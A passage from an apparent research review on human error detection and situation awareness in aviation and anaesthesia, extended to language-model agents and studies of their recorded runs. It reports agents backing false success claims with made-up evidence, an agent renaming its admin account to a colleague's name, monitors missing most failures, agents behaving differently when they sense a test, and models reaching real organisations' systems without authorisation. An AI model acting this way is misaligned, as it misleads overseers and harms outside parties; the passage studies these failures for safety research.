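Alexander could also identify the cue for 90 of the errors that the crew caught and she had classified by type. Routine checks revealed 17 of the 36 lapses. For the 37 mistakes, the main cues were the outcome of an action (13) and routine checks (12). The 17 slips were spread almost evenly over routine checks, checks prompted by suspicion, outcomes of actions and the behaviour of the aircraft. Again, the three types did not differ significantly.

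The result for lapses is still interesting because standard checks caught so few errors in the think-aloud studies. Pilots make routine checks on a schedule, so they look at the settings even when nothing reminds them of the forgotten step. But these checks often came late, after the aircraft had already left its assigned altitude or course. Interruptions by other people contributed to 20 of the lapses and none of the slips, as one would expect if lapses are failures to retrieve an intention.

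Unexpectedly, pilots themselves detected 12 of 24 knowledge-based errors but only 3 of 29 rule-based ones. Alexander suggests that people solving an unfamiliar problem feel unsure and check whether their solution worked, while people applying a familiar rule feel confident and don't check. The numbers are small, but some mistakes may be hard to detect because the person feels no doubt, even when the evidence is available.

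### Errors that nobody writes down

Researchers can calculate a detection rate only if they also know about the errors people missed. Allwood and Rizzo's group could count missed errors from their recordings, but a diary contains only errors that the person eventually noticed, remembered and bothered to write down. This probably partly explains the low figure for action-based detection in Sellen's study, since hardly anyone would record every typing error they fixed within a second.

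Incident reports have the same problem in a stronger form. Suppose that people make $N$ errors of some type, correct a share $c$ of them at once, and report a share $q$ of the rest. The number of reports is then

$$R = N(1 - c)\,q$$

Suppose pilots make 1,000 slips and 100 mistakes, immediately correct 98% of the slips and 60% of the mistakes, and report half of the rest. The database will receive reports of 10 slips and 20 mistakes, so mistakes will look twice as common as slips, although pilots made ten times as many slips. Researchers can't calculate the correction rate $c$ from the number of reports $R$ without knowing the number of errors $N$ and the proportion of uncorrected errors that pilots report, $q$.

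Who detects the error also affects $q$. Alexander points out that when a controller has seen a violation, pilots tend to file a report to protect themselves. The large share of reported errors that controllers detected is therefore a poor measure of how well controllers detect errors.

A 1962 hospital study by Barker suggests how many errors can go unreported. An observer watched nine nurses give medicines and recorded 93 errors, including missed doses, wrong doses and drugs that nobody had ordered. According to Alexander's summary, the nurses noticed none of them. Barker's group estimated that about 51,000 such errors occurred in a year in which staff filed 36 reports, or one for every 1,400 errors. Only about a tenth of the total were doses given more than half an hour early or late, which a busy nurse might not regard as errors.

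Combining several kinds of evidence can partly fill these gaps. Bove (2002), in *Development and Validation of a human error management taxonomy*, applied the same basic scheme to air traffic controllers' errors in incident reports, interviews and video recordings of simulator sessions. Two instructors helped review the recordings and explained the errors in them, so this material could include errors that the controllers had missed. An agent's trajectory is more like these recordings than like a diary. The harness records each step whether or not anyone noticed an error, but somebody still has to find the errors in the record.

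## Situation awareness in aviation and anaesthesia, and how it is measured

Many of the pilots in Alexander's incident reports did what they meant to do. The captain who waited for the automatic voice calls before his hard landing followed his plan but was wrong about when the calls would come. Human factors specialists would say that he had poor situation awareness. A wrong picture of the situation produces wrong expectations, so a bad outcome may not look like an error.

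### Three levels and how each can fail

*Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Endsley, 1995) set out the model of perception, comprehension and projection that most later research uses.

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute and must level off at 10,000 feet. As it passes 9,000 feet, the pilot reads the altitude and the rate of climb (perception), realises that nobody has set the autopilot to level off (comprehension), and works out that the aircraft will pass 10,000 feet in 30 seconds (projection). Perception fails if the pilot is looking elsewhere. Comprehension fails if the pilot reads both instruments correctly but assumes that the autopilot will stop the climb. Projection fails if the pilot knows that the autopilot is not set but thinks the aircraft will take another minute to reach 10,000 feet.

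*Three Quarters of Preventable Patient Harm Stems from Situation Awareness Breakdowns* (Tscholl, Hunn and Gasciauskaite, 2024) gives an example from the operating room. An anaesthetist sees the patient's blood pressure falling, then more blood in the suction canisters and an increasingly nervous surgeon. Together these signs suggest bleeding. If the bleeding is severe, the anaesthetist will need help and can phone for it early.

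Endsley also drew up a list of the ways each level can fail. Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, applied it to incidents that German hospital staff had reported:

| Level | Ways to fail | A reported case |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The data are missing, hard to detect, not watched, misread or forgotten | Staff moved a patient without a monitor and found a systolic blood pressure of 60 on arrival |
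| Comprehension | The person has no adequate mental model (an understanding of how something works), uses the wrong one, or relies too much on default values | An anaesthetist assumed that a prepared syringe contained a strong painkiller, but nobody had added the drug |
| Projection | The mental model is inadequate, or the person expects current trends to continue | An anaesthetist did not prepare for a difficult intubation, although the patient had a scar from an earlier tracheostomy |

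Forgetting counts as a failure of perception on this list, so many lapses belong there. Failures of comprehension and projection mostly lead to mistakes.

People can also regain situation awareness after losing it. In another of the German reports, a team put a breathing tube into a patient but measured no carbon dioxide in the breath. They assumed that the airway was blocked and forced air in, while the patient's oxygen level fell. They called in a senior doctor, who looked through a bronchoscope and found the tube in the oesophagus. The team had perceived the missing carbon dioxide but misunderstood it, and someone new to the situation corrected them, as in Woods's simulated nuclear emergencies.

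### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, Flight 401 was approaching Miami when the light confirming that the nose wheel was down did not come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and tried to find out why. The first officer removed the light assembly and jammed it when he tried to put it back. The captain sent the flight engineer below the cockpit to check whether the wheel was down.

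Meanwhile the aircraft began to descend. Investigators thought that a pilot had probably pushed against the control column, which released the autopilot's hold on the altitude. A chime sounded when the aircraft had drifted 250 feet from its set height, but nobody reacted. A controller saw a reading of 900 feet on his radar and asked how things were coming along. He did not mention the altitude, because such readings were often briefly wrong, and the crew answered that they wanted to turn back to the airport. About 20 seconds later the first officer noticed that something had happened to the altitude and asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. The aircraft hit the Everglades within seconds, and 101 of the 176 people on board died. The nose wheel had been down all along, and the bulbs in its indicator had burned out.

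This counts as a failure to monitor available data on Endsley's list, since the altimeters showed the descent. But the pilots believed that the autopilot was holding their altitude, which gave them a reason not to look at them. A failure of comprehension can therefore cause a failure of perception, and the facts do not determine which level an analyst should assign the accident to.

### How often each level fails

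Jones and Endsley (1996) made such choices for 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the database that Alexander also used. They classed 76.3% of the errors as failures of perception, 20.3% as failures of comprehension and 3.4% as failures of projection.

Data on situation awareness errors came later in anaesthesia than in aviation. David Gaba, Steven Howard and Stephen Small introduced the concept of situation awareness to anaesthesia in 1995, arguing that anaesthetists, like pilots, manage complex situations that change quickly. Schulz, Endsley and others revived it in a 2013 review. But according to Schulz and colleagues, nobody had measured how often situation awareness errors occurred anywhere in health care before their own study.

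The researchers took reports from 2013 in strict order until they had 200 that concerned an individual hospital patient. Two experts independently read each report. They first identified the critical action, such as giving the wrong drug, and then decided whether poor situation awareness had led to it and at which level. They found that it had in 163 cases (81.5%). Failures of perception accounted for 38.0% of all 200 cases, comprehension for 31.5% and projection for 12.0%.

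These shares include the incidents without an error of awareness, so they need converting before anyone compares them with the aviation figures. A later analysis of American malpractice claims for death or brain damage after anaesthesia found errors of awareness in 198 of 266 claims. As shares of the awareness errors alone, the results are:

| | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
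| Aviation incidents | 76.3% | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| German anaesthesia incidents | 46.6% | 38.7% | 14.7% |
| American malpractice claims | 42% | 29% | 29% |

Schulz and colleagues suggest that training and experience vary more in hospitals than in airlines. They also point out that a pilot always has an altimeter, whereas an anaesthetist must decide which measurements to take and whether a more invasive one is worth the risk. The second explanation also applies to computer-using agents, because they usually see only the files and pages they have chosen to open.

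The division into levels is less certain than the total. Researchers often measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. The two experts agreed on whether there was an error of awareness in 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.69. They agreed on the level in only 66.9%, with a kappa of 0.48, which is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. When related errors occurred at several levels, they also recorded only the most basic one. This rule favours perception and may hide many failures of comprehension.

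The experts knew how each incident had ended, which makes it easier to see what somebody should have known. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge this and note that staff report only a minority of incidents. To measure what people know before anything has gone wrong, researchers need to ask them during the task.

### Stopping the simulation to ask

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) does this in a simulator:

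1. Researchers analyse the job to find out what the operator needs to know at each level, and turn this into questions.
2. The operator starts the task without knowing when the interruptions will come.
3. At an unpredictable moment the simulation freezes and the displays go blank.
4. The operator answers questions such as "What is your altitude?" or "Which aircraft will come too close to each other if they stay on course?"
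5. The simulation resumes, and researchers later compare the answers with its record of the true state. For comprehension and projection, experts who know the full situation may have to supply the right answers.

For a numerical question that comes up at $n$ freezes, the score is the share of answers within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the truth:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|a_i - s_i| \leq \varepsilon\,\big]$$

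Here $a_i$ is the operator's answer and $s_i$ the true value. A crew in a simulated version of Flight 401 might answer "2,000 feet" at four freezes while the aircraft is at 2,000, 1,900, 1,500 and 900 feet. With a tolerance of 300 feet they would score 50%, and their wrong answer at the third freeze would reveal the false belief well before the crash.

Critics worried that the freeze might disrupt the task, or that the blank screens turned the exercise into a memory test. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids both problems by leaving the displays on and the task running. The operator accepts a question when ready, and researchers record how quickly he or she answers correctly. The idea is that an operator who does not remember an aircraft's altitude but knows exactly where to find it is still well informed. However, a busy operator can put off the question until the workload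 drops, so researchers may miss the moments when awareness is worst.

Self-ratings are the cheapest option. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate how demanding the situation was ($D$), how much attention they could supply ($S$) and how well they understood it ($U$), and researchers calculate

$$SA = U - (D - S)$$

The crew of Flight 401 might have rated their own situation awareness fairly high a minute before the crash, since they thought the aircraft was safely level and they had enough spare attention to deal with a light bulb. In most studies that used both methods, SART scores did not correlate significantly with SAGAT scores. Self-ratings seem to reflect workload and confidence more than accuracy. The gap between the two measures shows how often people misjudge their own awareness of a situation, which makes it useful for research on self-monitoring.

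Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared the question-based methods across 243 studies. SAGAT detected the differences researchers expected, such as between a good display and a poor one, in 94% of studies, SPAM in 64% and other real-time questions in 73%. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well. SPAM disrupted the operator's work in 40% of the studies that checked for disruption, and SAGAT did not.

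The inventor of SAGAT made this comparison, and the 94% applies only to studies that used SAGAT as she intended. Across all the studies, the figure was about 86%. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticised the same meta-analysis, first published online in 2019, for using statistical significance to score and select its results on performance. In a study of 20 people, for instance, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.26, the significant studies will all overstate it.

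The figure in that example is realistic. When Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers without this filter, the average correlation between situation awareness and performance was 0.26. Individual effects varied widely, with a plausible range of −0.15 to 0.60, and none of the ten kinds of measure showed much more than a medium effect. A later meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also describes the association with performance as moderate.

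Noisy measurement probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is. If the awareness score had a reliability of 0.5 and the performance score 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true one of $0.26/\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8}$, or about 0.41. Even then, most of the differences in performance would have other causes.

### Whether the concept explains anything

In 1995 the psychologist John Flach warned that explanations based on situation awareness can be circular. An investigator says that the crew acted wrongly because they had lost situation awareness, then cites the wrong action as evidence that they had lost it. In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended this criticism by calling situation awareness a folk model, meaning an everyday idea that sounds like an explanation but only replaces one label with another, and that no evidence could refute.

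A concept that covers nearly every accident cannot explain much about why one crew crashed and another did not, and some writing on safety is open to this criticism. Tscholl and colleagues call inadequate situation awareness "the root cause of most patient safety issues" and treat human errors in general as ultimately errors of awareness. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps that named a lack of situation awareness as the leading cause. It then quotes Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who observed that the phrase was everywhere but had no commonly accepted definition.

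Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness can be measured separately from performance, because researchers can compare what a person believes with the true state of the world. A pilot may understand a situation and still press the wrong button, or misunderstand it and still avoid an accident. They also argued that the concept helps in choosing a remedy. If operators do not see a warning, a designer can move it, but if they see it and misread it, they need training or a display that explains more.

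This seems a good answer for SAGAT, whose scores do not depend on how the task turns out. SAGAT's modest correlation with performance supports it, since the correlation would be almost perfect if SAGAT were just performance under another name. The answer works less well for analyses of incidents, in which experts start from a harmful action and work backwards. Two informed readers could describe 81.5% of the incidents in the German reports in terms of situation awareness, but that doesn't show that better awareness would have prevented them.

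Critics had also objected that people do not always move in order from perception to comprehension to projection. Endsley answered in 2015 that she had never meant the levels as a fixed sequence. People often begin with an idea of what is going on and use it to decide where to look, and they can fill in facts they have not observed, as the crew of Flight 401 did with their altitude.

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and others argue that situation awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, each part of which holds some of the information, rather than to any individual. On this view, the useful question about Flight 401 is why the correct altitude, shown on the altimeters and the controller's radar, never reached the people who needed it. The view arose partly from work on large organisations. In *Situation awareness measurement*, Salmon and colleagues reviewed existing techniques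 for use in military command and control, where losing track of one's own forces can lead to friendly fire. They concluded that no valid and reliable technique had yet emerged for that setting.

Endsley treats awareness as something in people's heads, even when she applies the idea to teams. A team has good awareness to the degree that every member knows what their own job requires, so a fact known only to someone who doesn't need it is no help. In one of the German reports, a medical student saw that an elderly man who had fallen was in pain when staff moved his head, and that nobody had fitted a neck brace. The student said nothing, and a scan later showed a broken neck. Both schools would call this a failure of communication. They disagree mainly about whether an altimeter can have awareness, and that dispute seems to matter less than finding where information wasn't passed on.

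### What an agent would need

The idea of distributed awareness applies to agents because an agent's information about a task is spread across the trajectory, the files it has edited, any notes it has kept and whatever the harness stores. The files can change while the trajectory stays the same, just as the altitude of Flight 401 changed while the crew were talking about a light.

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on the field's research needs, recommended work on AI systems that model their situation and task, including missing data and changing goals. The committee also asked whether a system could learn its own limits well enough to hand over to a person in time. It stressed that by "self-awareness" it meant only that a system tracks its own performance, not that it is conscious.

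Hildebrandt (2026), in *Governing the Transition to Action*, turned the theory into ten requirements for AI that supports people in dangerous work, such as air traffic control. He then judged three kinds of design against them. The first is a plain language model that answers questions. The second adds retrieval, which looks up relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. The third uses several agents with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things.

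| Requirement | What the system must do | Plain model | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time perception | Keep taking in current data | No | No |
| Structured comprehension | Combine the data into one coherent picture | Minimal | Partial |
| Projection | Model what will happen next | Minimal | No |
| Temporal depth | Keep a history, from seconds to weeks | No | Partial |
| Transparency | Let people inspect its current state | No | Partial |
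| Operator modelling | Estimate the person's workload and attention | No | No |
| Auditability | Record how each output came about | No | Partial |
| Governed activation | Follow explicit rules on when to inform, advise or act | No | No |
| Coherence between agents | Find and resolve contradictory assessments | No | No |
| Self-monitoring | Check the quality of its own processing | No | No |

He rated the multi-agent design as able to support all ten. The ratings are his own judgments of what each design could do in principle, and he did not test a working agent. "Supported" means that the design has a component for the job, so a supervisor agent might be present and still miss most errors.

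Hildebrandt's requirement for self-monitoring is nonetheless more specific than the usual advice to double-check. The system should detect when its inputs are out of date, when its confidence doesn't match the evidence, when it is outside the conditions it was validated for, and when its parts disagree. If it detects any of these problems, it must alert the operator and act more cautiously. He wants this built in explicitly because, in accident research, the operators often had not recognised that their own awareness had deteriorated.

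In an example from his design for a simulated control room, an aircraft turns off course to avoid bad weather. One agent predicts that it will come too close to another aircraft in four minutes, while a second agent predicts that the problem will resolve itself. The supervisor agent makes them reassess before the controller sees anything. If the danger is real, the system recommends a solution and marks it as urgent, but it never sends commands.

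Hildebrandt acknowledges a weakness in his own design: agents built on the same model are likely to make the same errors, so their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right. This is the problem of shared noise in Fleming and Daw's theory. He suggests using different models where safety depends on the check. His system also only reads data, whereas a coding agent changes the files it is reasoning about, so its own actions can make its understanding of them out of date.

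### A freeze probe for a coding agent

Researchers could apply Endsley's method to an agent almost directly. In an invented example, an agent is fixing how a program reads dates. After 40 steps, the harness stops the run, saves the files and the trajectory, and withdraws the agent's tools so that it cannot look anything up. The harness then gives the agent one question for each level of situation awareness.

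| Question | Agent's answer | True state |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: which files differ from the version you started with? | The date module and its test file | Those two and a settings file, which a formatting tool rewrote at step 22 |
| Comprehension: which tests fail now, and why? | One, which was already failing | One, which passed until the agent changed how the program handles time zones |
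| Projection: what will happen if you run the release script now? | It will finish, because it ignores old failures | It will stop at the failing test |

The harness can find the true answers by comparing file versions, running the tests on the original and current code, and trying the release script in a disposable copy. A simple score for the first question is the number of files on both lists divided by the number on either list, which gives 2/3. The other two answers are wrong. The error about the release script follows from the error about the test, so under Schulz and colleagues' rule only the error about the test, which is more basic, would count.

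An agent's situation awareness is in some ways easier to measure than a pilot's. Researchers can copy a saved run and question the copy, so the interruption doesn't affect the original run. They can also use a fresh copy for each question, so that the agent can't infer an answer from an earlier question, and repeat each question 20 times to see whether the agent's picture of the situation is stable.

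Blanking the displays is harder, because even without tools the agent still has everything it has read in its trajectory, including the line that reported the rewritten settings file. Removing the trajectory as well would leave almost nothing to test. The probe therefore resembles SPAM more than SAGAT: it measures whether the agent can find and use information that is still available. The amount of reasoning the agent writes before answering might serve as a rough counterpart to response time.

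The question could also create the awareness it is meant to measure. An agent may work out why a test fails only when asked, much as the word "Wait" made Tsui's models correct errors they had left alone. A correct answer would then show that the agent could work out the cause, not that it was already using that knowledge. Researchers could check this by watching the original agent, which is not questioned. If the copy says that the time-zone change broke the test, but the original still releases the program, the agent could identify the cause but did not act on it. An agent might also guess from the questions that it is being tested (situational awareness in the AI-safety sense) and take more care with its answers than with its work.

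To measure self-monitoring, the harness should also prompt the agent to rate how sure it is of each answer, as a variant of SAGAT called QUASA does with people. An agent that is wrong about the settings file but unsure of its answer has a reason to list the changed files before it goes on. It would have no such reason if it were certain, like the crew who thought the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet.

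The usefulness of the results would probably depend on the choice of questions. A question about which files have changed is easy to score automatically, but an agent could answer it correctly every time and still misunderstand what the user wanted. This is why Endsley's method begins with an analysis of what the operator needs to know. For agents, researchers would have to redo that analysis for each kind of task. They would then need to check, as researchers have for pilots and nurses, whether those with better scores complete more tasks correctly.

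## Recorded runs and incidents of language-model agents

Recorded runs let researchers count the errors an agent missed as well as those it caught. Reading the records takes a long time, so three studies from 2026 each used a language model for at least the first reading.

### How often agents recover without help

To build ReInBench, Duan and colleagues had two language models independently mark the errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Three researchers checked every label and reviewed the whole run when the models disagreed. An agent counted as having recovered from an error once the screen or a tool's reply showed that the problem was gone. The final dataset contains 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them.

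| Model | Tasks | Errors | Recovered without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025 version) | Web | 201 | 32.8% |

Together, the desktop agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors. The web agent did much worse, possibly for reasons other than the kind of task, since it also used a different model and harness. The web records also had no screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence that a problem had gone away.

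Sonnet 4.5 made fewer errors than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered from them more often, leaving 117 unresolved compared with 320. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%, so easier tasks don't explain the gap. All four models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may do better.

Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web. When the annotators could see the agent recognise its error, it usually did so about one step after the error began. A step ends with an observation, so one step later is the agent's first chance to react to a result, and most of these detections therefore look outcome-based. If an agent drafted a bad tool call in its reasoning but decided not to make it, ReInBench would record no error. The dataset therefore can't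 show how often agents catch an error from the action itself, a gap it shares with diary studies of people.

The one-step figure also comes only from errors that the agent recovered from, so it would exclude a run in which the agent took 30 steps to notice its error and then ran out of time. The annotators found no point of recognition in 172 of the 725 recoveries. A few recoveries took far longer than the median, up to 78 steps.

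Agents did not always complete the task after recovering from an error. Among the 727 runs that contained an error, they completed 60.0% of those in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. This is probably mostly because a single unresolved error can be enough to make a task fail. The runs with partial recovery may also have been harder, since they must contain at least two errors, while a run with no recovery may contain only one.

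Duan and colleagues also found that after an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. They suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the earlier recovery. But some types of error are easier to recover from than others, which could also explain the gap. An agent that could get out of the wrong text field at step 5 can probably do so again at step 20, even if it learned nothing in between. Separating these explanations would require knowing whether agents recover more often from the second error of a type than from the first.

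### Predicting which errors will last

If agents fix about half of their own errors, a supervisor who steps in at every error will often interrupt an agent that would have recovered on its own. Duan and colleagues therefore built ReCoF, a predictor that estimates at the moment of an error whether the agent will recover. Its input is the goal and up to five recent steps, including any screenshots.

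ReCoF combines two sources of evidence. A set of classifiers, trained on earlier errors, each give a score $p_j$ for how likely the error is to remain unresolved. A language model reads the same steps and gives a verdict $v$, which is 1 if it expects the error to remain and 0 if it expects a recovery. ReCoF then adds up the classifiers' scores, and the verdict changes how much each one counts:

$$w_j(v) = \alpha_j + (2v - 1)\,\beta_j$$

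Suppose ReCoF has learned $\alpha_j = 0.5$ and $\beta_j = 0.2$ for one classifier. That classifier's score gets a weight of 0.7 when the language model predicts that the error will remain and 0.3 when it predicts a recovery.

| Agent's model | Unresolved errors caught by the language model alone | Caught by ReCoF | ReCoF's warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.6% | 74.7% | 69.6% |
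| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | 64.4% | 72.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.4% | 58.9% | 71.1% |

About three in ten warnings were for errors the agent later fixed. The test set had only 238 errors, and the percentages for Kimi imply about 18 unresolved ones, so the differences between models mean little.

The researchers also gave ReCoF the step at which the error occurred, whereas a working harness would first need a way to detect the error. Nobody intervened in these runs, so the results don't show whether help would have worked on the errors ReCoF flagged. An agent may fail to recover because it lacks knowledge that a hint could supply, or because the website is broken.

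### When coding runs go wrong

ReInBench covers errors of every size, whereas Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, looked for the decisive error in each failed run. They collected 1,794 runs (610 successful and 1,184 failed) in which agents worked on 89 tasks at a command line. The agents used seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each with three harnesses.

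Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and two people then separately reviewed the full record. The reviewers agreed closely on the cause of the error (kappa 0.83), more than the experts who assigned anaesthesia incidents to levels of situation awareness (kappa 0.48). However, both reviewers had seen the same draft, which probably raised their agreement.

The reviewers marked three points in each failed run:

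- the decisive error, which led to the failure and was not necessarily the first error in the run
- lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course
- the first visible sign that something was wrong, if there was one

The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at step 12 and the first visible sign at step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Zhao and colleagues say the sign appeared about ten steps after the error, but that figure comes from comparing two separate medians and may not be the typical delay within a run. The medians for error and lock-in, for example, are five steps apart, but the median gap between the two events within a run is only one step.

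In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to enter the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked, which was natural because many commands print nothing when they succeed. It then built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first sign of the error came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the current folder was not in a repository. Printing the current folder's name at step 3 would have exposed the error.

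In one run, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro misinterpreted an error message. It tried to create a shared folder with sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error because sudo was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder, although the error did not show whether it had permission. It eventually created a folder somewhere else.

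Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unverified assumption (false premise) | 30.7% |
| Lacked knowledge of the field or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Chose a reasonable approach but carried it out wrongly | 8.8% |
| Met an obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misread output or an error message | 4.4% |
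| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acted before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

False premises are mistakes in Reason's sense, and forgotten requirements are often lapses. The category closest to slips, a reasonable approach carried out wrongly, accounts for only 8.8% of the failures. Agents may still make slips often and, like the pilots in Alexander's reports, correct most of them before any harm is done. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error.

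Successful and failed runs produced visible signs of error about equally often (74% and 72%). Before lock-in, agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on whether an error is visible than on whether the agent acts on it. But part of the gap in response rates arises because failed runs often lock in before the first visible sign appears, when the agent has nothing to respond to.

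Agents' behavior after lock-in looks much like fixation. In 24% of failed runs, the agent detected that something was wrong but spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong thing, for a median of 21 steps. In another 15%, it kept repeating the same approach. In 26% of failed runs, the agent supported a claim of success with made-up evidence, usually starting at or after lock-in. Measuring success by agents' own reports would hide these failures.

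A separate monitor did not catch most of the failures in time either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of a run, without the outcome, and judged whether the run had already locked in. It was right about 82% of the runs it flagged, but it found only 18.2% of the locked-in runs when given just the task name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. For errors caused by a neglected requirement, adding the requirements raised the detection rate from 3% to 22%, since a monitor can't tell that an agent has ignored an instruction without knowing the instruction. The monitor also read the agent's account of what it was doing, so it was less independent than the newcomers who corrected crews in the simulated nuclear emergencies.

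### Contrary evidence that agents did not use

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites the coding runs as evidence that the first error usually comes early and its symptoms much later. This claim is slightly too broad, because Zhao and colleagues timed the decisive error rather than the first error, and only in the 1,184 failed runs. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 other failures, mostly of teams of agents answering questions. The runs come from collections published in 2025, so the models date from that year or earlier.

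The error that led to the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained something that contradicted the error before the failure. What the agents did with this evidence varied:

| Response to the contrary evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| It was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
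| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| No agent saw it | 1 |

In 60 of the 68 runs (88%), an agent had the evidence but did not act on it. In one of these runs, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents tried to correct something in 34 runs, usually by changing the plan or trying again, but never fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but not the belief behind it, so the agent soon went wrong in the same way. The annotator judged that restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

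These numbers are weaker evidence about agents in general than they seem, because Wang and colleagues studied only failures. In each run they recorded the earliest error whose effects reached the end. An error that the agent had fully repaired would almost never meet this definition, so the lack of successful repairs is close to inevitable. The 88% figure has a similar problem. Suppose that 1,000 runs each contain an early false belief and evidence against it. Agents act on the evidence in 800 runs, of which 30 still fail, and ignore it in the other 200, all of which fail. Agents then ignored the evidence in 87% of the 230 failed runs, even though they acted on it in 80% of all runs.

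Claude did all the annotation, with a separate copy reading each run, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of its agreement with human annotators. For 88 of the runs, they did compare its work with existing human labels of the step that decided the failure. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs. It chose an earlier step than the label in 37 runs and a later one in 11. Some difference is reasonable, because Claude was looking for the origin of the error. The comparison does not test whether Claude judged the contrary evidence correctly.

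In 55% of the 29 runs from the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter stopped the run, and the harness rather than an agent printed the final answer. The agents in those runs had also made errors, but nobody can tell whether they would have recovered if the run had continued.

Wang and colleagues also describe a run from a different dataset, set in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it used the user management page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then addressed its question to Alex but sent it to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied the repository and its account still had the wrong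 name.

Two of the agent's observations had contained evidence of what was wrong, but the wait itself did not contradict anything the agent expected. The agent could not tell whether its colleague was slow to answer or had never received the question. Outcome-based detection requires an expectation that events can contradict, and silence can contradict "Alex will reply" only if the agent has some idea of when the reply should come. If it had expected a reply within five turns, it would have had a reason on the sixth to check who had received the message.

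### How far the likeness to people goes

People solving statistics problems caught most of their slips but only about half of their errors of method, and crews in simulated emergencies stuck with wrong diagnoses. The agents' records look similar. An agent working in the wrong text field often notices within a step or two, but one working in the wrong folder may continue there until the run ends.

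This similarity is mainly in the outcome. Any system that finds errors by comparing results with expectations will tend to show the same pattern, because a false belief also distorts the expectations.

The causes may be quite different. A crew that feels sure of a diagnosis may stop looking at an instrument, and an hour later may have forgotten what it showed. In 41 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent had the contrary evidence in its input but didn't use it or even mention it. One possible cause is that models tend to continue a text in line with what is already there, as in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which earlier errors led to more errors. None of the three studies of recorded runs tested this, and their records can't show whether the model had some internal signal of the error that it never put into words, as Gemma seemed to have for some of its wrong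 answers.

The resemblance to human fixation is closer in the 19 runs where an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on, because people who fixate also explain away contrary signs. Even in those runs, the record shows only what the agent wrote. People can be asked afterwards what they were thinking, though their answers may be unreliable too.

### Models that mistook real companies for a simulation

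The false beliefs in these datasets mostly led to failed tests, but in 2026 some agents' false beliefs had victims. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had reviewed its old test records after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had left an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

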